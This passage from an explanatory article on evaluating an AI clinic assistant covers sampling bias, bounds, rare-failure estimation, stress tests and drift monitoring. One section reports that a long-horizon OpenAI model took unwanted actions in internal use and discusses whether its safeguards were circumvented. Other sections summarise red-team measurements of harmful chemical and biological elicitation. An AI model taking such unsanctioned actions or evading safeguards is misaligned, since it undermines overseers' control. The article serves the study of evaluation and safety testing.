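A correlation of 0.01 is easier to judge as a difference in error rates. Here it means that the assistant fails on 2.6% of the shared requests and 3.2% of the others, a gap that few evaluators would rule out. In the earlier example, patients who sent 30% of the clinic's messages refused to share them, and the error rate was 2.5% on the shared messages and 4.7% on the rest. That is a correlation of about 0.06 in magnitude, and it means that the 7,000 shared messages estimate the overall error rate only about as accurately as 700 random ones would.

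How informative a sample is depends on the share of the population it covers. With the same correlation, half of the million requests would be as informative as a random sample of about 10,000. If the 100,000 requests came from ten million instead of one million, they would be only as informative as a random sample of about 100. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) points out that a sample covering 99% of the population would have almost no error, but this doesn't help someone whose sample covers only 10%.

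Meng applied the formula to surveys before the 2016 American presidential election, which together covered about 2.3 million people, or about 1% of eligible voters. The correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was only about −0.005, but it reduced the surveys' accuracy to that of a random sample of about 400 people.

Nobody can calculate the formula's ρ from the shared requests alone. In the election, the official count later provided the true result, but the clinic chain would have to grade some requests from people who didn't opt in.

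### Remedies and their assumptions

#### Reweighting on known features

The evaluator can weight the shared messages so that they match the whole log on features she knows, such as message type, language and how often the sender writes. The calculation is the same as for a random sample, but it depends on the stronger assumption that, within each group of messages with the same features, the assistant fails equally often on shared and unshared messages. Every group also needs some shared messages.

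In the example with 30% refusals, the shared messages have an error rate of 2.5%. If the patients who refused differ only in writing more about symptoms and emergencies, weighting by message type gives the correct 3.16%. If they write about the same things as everyone else but have more complicated illnesses, the mix of types already matches, so weighting leaves the estimate at 2.5%. The evaluator might even be reassured by the match. She should therefore choose features that predict failure, such as the number of medicines a patient takes, over ones that are easy to count.

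Another commenter on Jessica's post recommends thinking about generalisation in these terms, because researchers then ask which assumptions a result would need to generalise, rather than whether it does. Researchers can also steady their estimates for groups with little data by using data from similar groups. But if nobody with a rare illness shared a message, the model's estimate for such patients is based entirely on other people's messages.

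#### Bounds

She can instead calculate the lowest and highest error rates possible given the missing messages, an approach that the economist Charles Manski did much to develop. If the assistant got every missing message right, the overall rate would be 0.7 × 2.5%, or 1.75%. If it got every one wrong, the rate would be 31.75%. She doesn't have to assume anything about who refused, but the grades and the count of missing messages must be correct. With 22 requests missing out of 200, as in K-Bench, such bounds can be informative. For the clinic chain, with 90% missing, they run from 0.3% to 90.3%.

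To narrow the range, the evaluator has to make an assumption. If she assumes that the assistant fails on unshared messages at least as often as on shared ones, but at most three times as often, the range becomes 2.5% to 4.0%, which includes the true rate of 3.16%. Her upper limit of three is a judgment, but a clinician can challenge it much more easily than a correlation or a set of weights. If she graded only some of the shared messages, she would also need to add the ordinary margin of error.

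#### A small random sample

The most convincing check is a random sample from the whole population, graded the same way. If nurses wrote the prompts, she can draw this sample from the log. For patients who declined to share, she could contact a random few hundred and ask whether a nurse may grade one answer without keeping the message. This works only if most of them agree, or at least if those who agree are typical of those who don't. Otherwise, this smaller sample isn't representative either.

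A small sample detects only large biases. In the example with a million requests, the bias is 0.52 points, and a random sample of 1,100 has a standard error of the same size. It would take about 4,300 random requests for the bias to equal 1.96 standard errors. If a sample of 300 shows no significant difference, that is very weak evidence against a bias of this size, although a sample that small could have detected the nurse's 12.8%.

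Once she has measured a bias, she may want to use it to correct later results. If the shared requests gave 2.64% when the true rate was 3.16%, she could multiply next quarter's figure by 1.2. This works only if the same sorts of people keep opting in and the assistant keeps failing them in the same proportions, and a new model could change those proportions. A correction from another product, such as one based on OpenAI's replay of WildChat, is even less reliable.

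## Estimating rare and severe failures

Suppose that in 1% of possible emergencies, the clinic's assistant tells a patient who needs urgent help to wait. Possible emergencies make up 3% of messages, so this failure occurs in three of every 10,000 messages. These failures barely affect the domain error rate of 3.16%, but any one could kill someone. A random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 74% chance of containing none.

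### The rule of three

If the assistant fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of no failures in n independent random prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is about −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A proportional sample of 1,000 messages contains 30 possible emergencies. If the assistant makes no dangerous errors on those 30, the bound is 3/30, or 10% (9.5% without the approximation). That result is therefore consistent with a failure rate more than nine times the true one.

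| Upper bound on the failure rate in emergencies | Emergencies needed, with no failures | Random messages needed to include that many |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | About 970 |
| 1% | 299 | About 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 100,000 |

If the model fails on one of n emergencies, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need 473 emergencies for a bound of 1%. The clinics receive only about 300 emergencies a quarter, so even with no failures, a bound of 0.1% would require every emergency from ten quarters.

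Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. If the clinic's grader notices only half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that researchers also apply the rule within subgroups. Finding no dangerous answers in 300 emergencies, 30 of them in Spanish, gives a bound of 1% overall but 10% for Spanish speakers.

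*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests. If a model fails on none of them, that is enough to rule out a 1% failure rate on similar requests, but not a 0.1% rate. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% is about 14 times as likely to get this clean result as a model with a rate of 1%. A model with a rate of 0.05% is only 1.3 times as likely to get it as one with a rate of 0.1%, so a clean result hardly helps to distinguish those two rates.

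### Oversampling and risk scores

The evaluator can seek out emergencies instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. If she tests 250, as in the equal set, and finds no failures, the upper bound on failures is 1.2% of emergencies. Emergencies make up 3% of messages, so this equals 0.036% of all messages.

But this covers only the messages she has classified as emergencies. If a dangerous failure can occur in any type of message, the equal set gives a weaker guarantee than a random sample. If its 250 administration messages show no failures, the failure rate for that type could still be as high as 1.2%. Administration makes up 60% of the traffic, so those failures could occur in up to 0.72% of all messages. A random sample of 1,000 with no failures would lower that bound to 0.3%.

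*Importance sampling* uses a risk score for each message instead of a few fixed groups. A cheap model might estimate how likely the assistant is to fail on each message, and the evaluator then draws high-scoring messages more often. Let p(x) be the chance that a single uniform random draw picks message x, q(x) the chance under her scheme, and z(x) 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With n draws, her estimate is:

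(1/n) Σ z(x) p(x)/q(x)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) works like a Horvitz–Thompson weight, so the estimate is correct on average if every message on which the assistant could fail has some chance of selection. Ideally, she would draw messages in proportion to their chance of failure, but she doesn't know those chances, so she has to rely on the score.

Suppose the score puts 5% of messages in a high-risk group that contains all the dangerous failures. If she draws 900 of her 1,000 messages from that group, she can expect five or six failures instead of 0.3. The standard error falls from 0.055 to 0.013 percentage points. Random sampling would need about 18,000 messages to reach the same precision.

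Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine risk scores with strata. They divide the items into strata and give each stratum j a number of labels n_j in proportion to its share of the items, w_j. Within each stratum, they draw items according to the score and weight the results:

Σ w_j × (1/n_j) Σ z(x) p_j(x)/q_j(x)

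The researchers tested the method in repeated simulations on six datasets. The table shows how many times smaller the method's mean squared error was than that of random sampling. A value of 9 for 100 labels means that a random sample would need about 900 labels to do as well.

| Data and number of labels | Error rate | Strata only | Score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary data, 500 | 0.44% | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
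| MNIST (handwritten digits), 100 | 0.99% | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer, 50 | 2.46% | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits, 80 | 3.78% | Not reported | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Credit default, 500 | 18.88% | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The gains were largest where errors were rarest. On the breast cancer data, the score alone did worse than random sampling, but the score with strata did better. On Digits, the score did better without strata. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combination beats its components only under certain conditions, which an evaluator can't fully check before she has labels. They also tested only classifiers, which report a confidence for each prediction that can serve as a risk score. An assistant that writes free text may not provide as good a score.

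In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling on language models. They took school mathematics problems with replaceable names and numbers, generated about 100,000 versions of each, and learned over ten rounds which values caused failures. On one problem, for example, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a fraction in the question was 2/7.

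For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many test runs as the method to reach the same precision. The next-largest gain for any pairing of model and problem was about 17-fold, and on another problem Gemini showed almost no gain. The method works well when a few features of the input account for most failures. Kim and colleagues made such patterns easier to find by counting a failure only when the majority of several answers was wrong, which filters out occasional slips. Those slips still matter to the clinics, because a patient receives only one answer.

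### Keeping every rare case

An evaluator who can identify the rare cases in advance can keep them all and sample only the common ones. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi et al., 2026) did this for money-laundering detection, with two large test sets of synthetic bank transactions.

| | HI-Small | LI-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions in the full test set | 1,015,669 | 1,384,810 |
| Illicit transactions, all kept | 1,251 | 756 |
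| Legitimate transactions sampled | 2,502 | 1,512 |
| Compact test set | 3,753 | 2,268 |
| Reduction | 271 times | 611 times |

The researchers first scored every transaction with conventional detection models. They kept all the legitimate transactions that looked suspicious (363 in one set and 269 in the other), since detectors were most likely to flag those by mistake. They drew the rest at random from three groups, defined by how unsure the models were, and applied Horvitz–Thompson weights.

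The compact set includes every illicit transaction, so it gives a detector's exact *recall*, the share of illicit transactions the detector catches. Sampling error affects only its *precision*, the share of flagged transactions that are illicit. Outside the suspicious group, each sampled legitimate transaction stands for about 470 others on average in HI-Small and 1,100 in LI-Small, so a few extra false alarms there can change the precision estimate a lot.

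To test the design, Nitarach and colleagues used one detector's scores to choose the sample and then evaluated a different detector, repeating the draw 500 times. The typical error in F1, which combines precision and recall, was between 0 and 2.58 percentage points, compared with 4.44 to 7.41 when they sampled the legitimate transactions uniformly. But the 95% intervals were 27 to 55 points wide on average, so an evaluator with only one sample would probably have a good estimate without being able to show it. The two detectors were also similar kinds of model and used the same input features, so they probably made similar mistakes. The scores may be a much poorer guide to a language model's mistakes.

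The weights matter in a set like this. Seven language models flagged most of the transactions, and on HI-Small about a third of their flags were correct because a third of the compact set is illicit. With weights, their precision was about 0.12%, no better than flagging everything. This isn't strong evidence about the models' ability, because the prompts didn't clearly identify the transaction to judge.

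The clinic's evaluator could similarly keep all 300 of last quarter's emergencies and sample 600 other messages, though someone would first have to find the 300 among 10,000 messages. An assistant that told every patient to call an ambulance would be right on a third of this set, although only 3% of patients' messages are possible emergencies. Keeping every rare message can also still miss rare failures. If the assistant handled all 300 emergencies safely, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate for next quarter's emergencies.

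### When the risk score misses a kind of failure

Suppose two of the three dangerous failures per 10,000 messages involve obvious emergencies, which the score places in its high-risk 5%. The third involves a patient who asks to move an appointment and mentions chest pain in the last line. That message gets a low risk score. The evaluator again draws 900 messages from the high-risk group and 100 from the rest.

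About 99% of the time, her sample will contain no failure of the hidden kind. Her estimate will then centre on 0.02% instead of the true rate of 0.03%, with a standard error of about 0.01 points, and nothing in the sample will show that a kind of failure is missing. In the other 1% of samples, a hidden failure appears and counts as 0.95% of all messages, which makes her estimate about 30 times too high. The method gives the correct rate when averaged over many samples, but she has only one.

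If the evaluator drew nothing from the low-risk group, she could never find the failure hidden there. Kim and colleagues guard against this by drawing 10% to 50% of the sample uniformly, so that every input has some chance of selection and no failure gets a weight above ten. Mixing in random messages prevents the worst errors, but 100 of them are very unlikely to include a one-in-10,000 failure, and even 1,000 would include one less than 10% of the time. She might do better to read patients' complaints, which don't depend on the score.

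### Extrapolating to deployment scale

When a test finds failures, an evaluator can multiply the failure rate by the expected number of requests, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does. At three dangerous failures per 10,000 messages and 40,000 messages a year, the clinics should expect 12 dangerous failures a year. If the test finds no failures, the same calculation gives an estimate of zero, however many messages arrive.

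Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from prompts that did not fail. A model's answers vary, so a message that received a safe answer once might receive a dangerous one in a thousand tries. They call the chance of the unwanted behaviour on a given prompt its *elicitation probability*, and forecast how high it will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set:

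1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment.

The straight line is an assumption from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1-in-1,000 chance. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. The forecast for 10,000 prompts is therefore 1.8, or a 1.6% chance, and for 100,000 prompts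 it is 1.08, or 8.3%.

The main test used 100,000 generated requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

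The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method can therefore give useful warnings, but a low forecast is weak evidence of safety.

To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in other words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the computation needed to estimate the chance of any harmful answer to a prompt. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with sampled answers and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. In all their tests, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same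 source.

The method did worse in a later test on real users' prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to 85,601 WildChat prompts from conversations marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The typical forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, it was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, depending on the model.

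This was a harsh test, because it used only 44 prompts for each forecast and reported each model's worst case. With 5,000 prompts, a similar forecast for one of the smallest models was slightly too high on average. But Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that better curve-fitting can't help if a rare kind of prompt is missing from the sample, because the line then describes only the other kinds. For example, a thousand ordinary messages about appointments can't show how the assistant responds to one that ends by mentioning chest pain.

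### What a stress test establishes

A stress test shows that a failure can occur under particular conditions, so a nurse who finds a failure should record the full message, the model version, the system prompt, any tools and how many attempts she made. Engineers need those details to reproduce it, and clinicians can then judge whether a patient might write something similar.

The failure rate in a stress test depends on how the testers search. If the nurses write 200 difficult messages and the assistant fails on 40, the rate is 20%, but it rises to 100% if they keep only the messages that cause a failure. According to Kaur, the testing procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method can all change the rate even when the model stays the same. This is why OpenAI's difficult prompts gave a poor forecast for non-violent crime. A stress test can estimate the failure rate in real use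 only if the evaluator knows each prompt's chance of being selected from real traffic and weights the results accordingly, which makes the test a form of importance sampling.

A stress test that often causes failures can still be poor at telling safe systems from unsafe ones. Kaur imagines a procedure that causes failures in 90% of attempts on unsafe models and 10% on safe ones. A single attempt without a failure is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the rate on safe models were 85% instead of 10%, even five attempts in a row without a failure would be weaker evidence of safety than that single attempt.

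Stress tests can still guide improvement even if they don't measure how often failures occur in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw it take unwanted actions that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built adversarial tests from those incidents. The company reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in later use.

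This is encouraging because the improvement carried over from deliberately selected failures to ordinary work. But OpenAI gives no figures for the change, and it also introduced new monitoring before restoring access. It reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since. Without the number of sessions, outsiders can't use the rule of three to bound the rate of serious circumventions, and even with that number, the bound would cover only those the monitoring could detect.

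## Choosing, combining and updating the three methods

An evaluator can build a prompt set from a taxonomy, a usage log or an expert blueprint. The methods differ most in where their weights come from.

| | Taxonomy | Usage log | Expert blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of categories | Published classifications, or the evaluator's own ideas | Real requests, which someone sorts afterwards | Practitioners' account of the work |
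| Source of weights | None, only quotas | Counts of real requests | Ratings of frequency and importance |
| What it tends to miss | Anything its designers didn't think of | Non-users, people who refuse consent, and rare dangers | Requests outside the job, and untidy wording |
| Access and labour | No private data, but a lot of writing and checking | Private messages, which need cleaning, reconstruction and grading | Experts' time, and sometimes a large survey |
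| Strongest claim | How systems compare on each category of the prompts | A domain error rate with a margin of error | Performance weighted by what experts consider important |

An evaluator can estimate a domain's error rate with an ordinary margin of error only if she samples messages at random from a log and loses few of them before the test. She doesn't always need that rate. To find out which of two assistants handles Spanish emergencies better, she would learn more from 200 prompts written for that purpose than from 1,000 random messages, of which about three would be Spanish emergencies.

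### A complete set for the clinic's assistant

Suppose the log for October to December 2026 has 10,000 messages that patients allow the clinic network to use for testing. The evaluator draws 2,000 at random, and nurses sort them into the four message types. At 15 seconds per message, this takes about eight hours. Grading an answer might take three minutes, so she tests only half of the sorted messages. She adds 200 written prompts, which she scores separately.

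| Part of the set | Prompts | How she gets them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 400 | At random from 1,200 sorted messages | Domain |
| Medication | 300 | At random from 500 sorted messages | Domain |
| Symptoms | 240 | All the sorted messages of this type | Domain |
| Possible emergencies | 60 | All the sorted messages of this type | Domain |
| Dangers missing from the log | 100 | Clinicians write five versions of each of 20 situations | Stress |
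| Attempts to cause errors | 100 | Testers write five versions of each of 20 situations | Stress |

For the fifth row, doctors and nurses list dangerous situations before they look at the log, then write prompts for the ones missing from it, such as a sudden loss of vision. These prompts can't count towards the domain score because they have no known probability of being selected. Including them would hardly change the score anyway, since a situation that occurs once in 10,000 messages can add at most 0.01 percentage points. The testers' prompts might include a request to move an appointment, with chest pain mentioned in the last line.

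Suppose the assistant makes 4, 12, 19 and 12 errors on the four types of real message. Weighting the error rates by the shares in the 2,000 sorted messages gives a domain error rate of 3.2%. Because she estimated those shares from a sample, the standard error needs an extra term:

SE = √[Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h + Σ W_h(p_h − p)²/2,000]

The result is 0.49 points, and the extra term accounts for about 3% of the variance, so sorting more messages would barely help. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) recommends the usual formula for choosing a sample size. By that formula, a simple random sample would need about 1,180 graded messages for a margin of error of one point. This design gives a slightly smaller margin with 1,000.

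The domain score supports this sentence:

> "We estimate that the assistant gets 3.2% of the messages in our October to December 2026 log wrong (95% interval: 2.2% to 4.1%)."

A forecast for the next quarter also needs the assumption that patients will keep sending similar messages.

Now suppose the assistant gives unsafe replies to 20 of the 200 written prompts, spread over six situations. The stress score supports a different sentence:

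> "In 6 of 40 situations that we chose for their danger or difficulty, the assistant gave an unsafe reply to at least one of five versions."

The evaluator should never average the two scores. Pooling all 1,200 prompts would give an error rate of 5.6%. If the testers and clinicians then wrote 200 more prompts with the same failure rate as their earlier ones, the pooled figure would rise to 6.2%, although the assistant hadn't changed. An improvement on parking questions could also hide a new failure in emergencies. The network can avoid both problems by setting a separate limit for each score.

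### Before launch, or without access to the log

Before launch, the evaluator can get provisional weights by asking receptionists and nurses to tally two weeks of phone calls and emails. She might then test 250 prompts of each type, taking as many as possible from patients' old emails and having nurses write the rest. She can keep the 200 stress prompts, since they don't depend on a log. Her main result supports only a cautious sentence:

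> "The assistant got 3% wrong on old emails and on prompts our nurses wrote, weighted to match two weeks of calls and emails. We don't yet know its error rate on the messages patients send to the app."

The evaluator should quickly replace this estimate with one based on real messages. At 10,000 messages a quarter, about 770 arrive each week. If nurses check every reply in the first week, they protect patients and give the evaluator an error rate with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. The first patients to try the assistant may not be typical, though, so she should repeat the check a month or two later.

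An outside evaluator's best option is to ask the network to draw a random sample by her rules and run the test on its own computers. She would need some way to check that it followed the rules, such as watching the draw. If the network refuses, she can test 250 donated or written messages of each type and report four error rates:

> "The assistant got 1%, 4%, 8% and 20% of the prompts wrong in our four sets, respectively. We don't know how often patients send each type."

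Even if those prompts are typical of their types, the domain error rate could be from 1% to 20%. The range narrows a lot if she learns something about the mix. For example, if medication and symptoms have their usual shares and emergencies make up between 1% and 6% of messages, the rate is between 2.8% and 3.7%.

### Forum AI's mixture

The evaluation company Forum AI combines similar sources to test how chatbots handle political news. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of prompt. Real prompts come from forums and social media, with little editing. Experts write other prompts to test edge cases and particular kinds of bias. Synthetic prompts fill gaps and provide matched versions of a question from different ideological positions. The company labels each prompt by policy area, type of task and complexity, which gives 180 combinations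 before any additions for particular customers.

Forum AI aims to keep 65% of the set the same from one evaluation to the next and refreshes the rest as the news changes. It fixes the core set before each run, so a model's results can't influence the choice of prompts. It also keeps the prompts secret to stop developers from optimising for them.

As described, this mixture can't be used to estimate an error rate for the domain. Goldfarb and colleagues want the set both to resemble real use and to probe known weaknesses, and they acknowledge that these goals conflict. They don't report the proportions of the three sources, any weights, or how likely each prompt was to be selected. Suppose a model fails on 4% of the real prompts, 15% of the experts' prompts and 2% of the synthetic ones. Its overall failure rate is 6.25% if half of the prompts are real and the rest are split evenly between the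 other two sources, but 7% if all three sources contribute equally. Even the real prompts come from a different sampling frame, a forum, where people may write differently than they would to a chatbot.

The automated grader adds its own errors. Its F1 score against experts' verdicts on neutrality was 0.86, which may be good enough to compare models but leaves a lot of doubt about a failure rate of a few percent.

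The mixture is better suited to comparing models on difficult political questions. To estimate the error rate across the domain, Forum AI would need to draw a random sample of the political questions people ask chatbots and score it separately.

Refreshing the set can also change the overall score. If a model keeps failing on 5% of the fixed part but its failure rate on the refreshed part rises from 5% to 10%, perhaps because a war has started, the total rises from 5% to 6.75%. Scoring the two parts separately would show where the change came from.

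### When patients' messages change

If possible emergencies rise from 3% to 6% of the clinic's messages and administration falls to 57%, the assistant's domain error rate rises from 3.16% to 3.73% (0.57% + 1.00% + 0.96% + 1.20%), even though it is as good as before at each type of message. A change in what users ask is called *drift*.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures drift in English prompts from WildChat using MAUVE, a similarity score that falls towards 0 as two collections of text grow less alike. The score averaged 0.54 between prompts from earlier and later periods, but only 0.05 between prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo. Opening in a new region might therefore change the clinic network's prompts more than a few months would. The study also reports large losses in performance,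 but for small models trained on one group's prompts and tested on another's, so the results don't show how much a general chatbot's performance would fall.

Prompt sets don't always age quickly, as RealClawBench's comparison with later sessions showed, so the clinic's evaluator has to check her own log.

#### Monitoring and reweighting

Nurses can sort 1,000 random messages each quarter in about four hours. If emergencies have doubled, they will find about 60 instead of 30, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The sample should cover the whole quarter, because OpenAI found that failure rates varied from week to week even within one deployment.

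The evaluator can then multiply each type's old error rate by its new share and add the results to get 3.73%, without running new tests. Like the method in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026), this assumes that only the mix of types has changed and that the messages she tested are still typical of their types.

That assumption can fail. In the earlier example, the assistant got 8% of clear emergency messages and 56% of vague ones wrong, and a quarter of emergency messages were vague. Suppose the network closes its phone line, and patients who would have explained their problem to a receptionist now send vague messages. If half of emergency messages become vague, the error rate for emergencies rises from 20% to 32%. The domain error rate is then 4.45%, but reweighting by message type would still give 3.73%.

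Reweighting is still useful for explaining a change. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026) describes a system for online experiments that monitors changes in the size of each stratum and shows staff both the raw and the reweighted results. The clinic's evaluator could similarly report 3.16% under the old mix and 3.73% under the new one, so that nobody blames the assistant for a change in what patients send.

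#### New prompts and a fixed part

The evaluator can detect a change within a type of message only by using new messages, but she also needs some old ones to compare versions of the assistant. Suppose she can grade 1,000 random messages a quarter, and two versions' results on the same message have a correlation of 0.5.

| Division of the 1,000 messages | Standard error of the current rate, from new messages | Standard error of the change between versions, from fixed messages |
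|---|---|---|
| 650 fixed, 350 new | 0.93 points | 0.69 points |
| 300 fixed, 700 new | 0.66 | 1.01 |

Forum AI's 65% fixed share makes sense for tracking models over time. The clinic network mainly wants to know the current error rate, so it should probably use a larger share of new messages. If it can still run the old version, it can test both versions on the new messages and keep an even smaller fixed share.

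A small fixed set is enough to catch large mistakes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends sets of 50 to 200 cases that developers can run after every change. In one experiment, adding general rules to the user prompt reduced the number of cases a small model passed from 26 of 30 to nine. Commey warns that the experiments' test suites are too small to estimate reliability in production.

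Rudd and colleagues advise developers to keep test sets up to date, partly by adding problems users report. The clinic's evaluator should put these reported problems in the stress set, because patients complain mostly about messages the assistant got wrong.

### When the graders change

A measured error rate can also rise because graders have become stricter. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing pairs of unchanged models. For the same pair, the share of votes that rated both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters also became harsher over time, so a change in who voted doesn't fully explain the trend. In 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Comparisons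 between models were therefore more stable than judgments of whether an answer was good enough.

An error rate depends on judgments of the second kind. The standards of nurses who follow written rules may drift less than those of Chatbot Arena's visitors, but the evaluator can check for drift. She could store 200 old answers, including many borderline ones, and mix them with the new answers each quarter. If the nurses fail 20 of the old answers one quarter and 40 the next, their standards have changed. Chen and colleagues found that a similar correction, based on votes about other unchanged models, reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

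*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies the same idea to AI graders, which suppliers may update without notice. The current grader regularly rescores a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. Those answers never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the grader. The method detected an unannounced change of grader version in all 60 test runs and correctly attributed the effect of stricter grading instructions to the grader in 110 of 120 runs.

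Li also shows that checking too often with ordinary statistical tests causes false alarms. A common procedure, which repeats the test whenever a new result arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Even if the clinic's evaluator checked only weekly, 52 independent tests a year at the usual 5% level would give her a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. She should use a method designed for repeated checks, as Li does, or test less often.

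### Obstacles to monitoring

Many organisations find this kind of monitoring difficult. For NIST's report AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected practitioners' views at three workshops with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. The report doesn't measure how common each obstacle is, but several of them would affect the clinic network:

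- **Missing correct answers.** Nobody knows whether a reply was right until a nurse grades it, which is slow and expensive.
- **Scattered logs.** The app, the appointment system and the model's supplier may each hold part of the record, so the evaluator may be unable to reconstruct what the assistant saw.
- **Privacy.** Someone has to read patients' messages to check the assistant's replies.
- **Timing.** Practitioners haven't agreed how often to monitor a system, or which events should trigger a new evaluation.

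Privacy law and promises to customers can prevent companies from sharing logs with outside evaluators. Third-party evaluations are also often one-off events, according to one workshop participant, and a single evaluation can't detect drift.

The clinic network could reasonably test every quarter and whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or how patients can reach it. The nursing examination's three-year cycle would be far too slow for a product whose model might change several times a year.

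### What a report should disclose

To interpret an error rate, readers need to know how the evaluator chose the prompts and graded the responses. AI developers often leave out even simpler details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The analysis drew on existing databases, so it may have missed details that developers published elsewhere.

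Survey researchers have more established rules. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) expects pollsters to disclose when they collected their data, and its *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) extends this to the dates of any content that researchers analyse with AI. The US Census Bureau's *Minimal Information to Accompany Any Report of Survey or Census Data* also calls for a discussion of non-sampling errors, which for an AI evaluation would include grading mistakes. The clinic's evaluator could fit the essentials into a short table.

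| Item | What her report would state |
|---|---|
| Domain | Messages in English or Spanish that adult patients send through the app |
| Dates | Messages from October to December 2026, tested in January 2027 |
| Frame | The 10,000 messages in the log that patients allow the network to test |
| Exclusions | Another 400 messages, whose senders refused |
| Selection chances | About 1 in 15 for administration, 1 in 8 for medication, and 1 in 5 for symptoms and emergencies |
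| Weights | 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%, from 2,000 random messages that nurses sorted |
| Clusters | Several messages from some patients, and five versions of each written situation |
| Grader | Nurses using written rules, and how often two nurses disagreed about the same reply |

For probability samples, AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* require the margin of error and a statement of whether it accounts for weighting and clustering. Reports on other samples may include a measure of precision only if they define it and describe it in detail. By that standard, the evaluator shouldn't report her pre-launch result with an unexplained "plus or minus one point", because nurses wrote many of the prompts.

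She should also publish the error rate and the number of prompts for each message type. Another clinic network, where emergencies make up 6% of messages, could then calculate that its own error rate would be about 3.7%, provided its patients write in much the same way.
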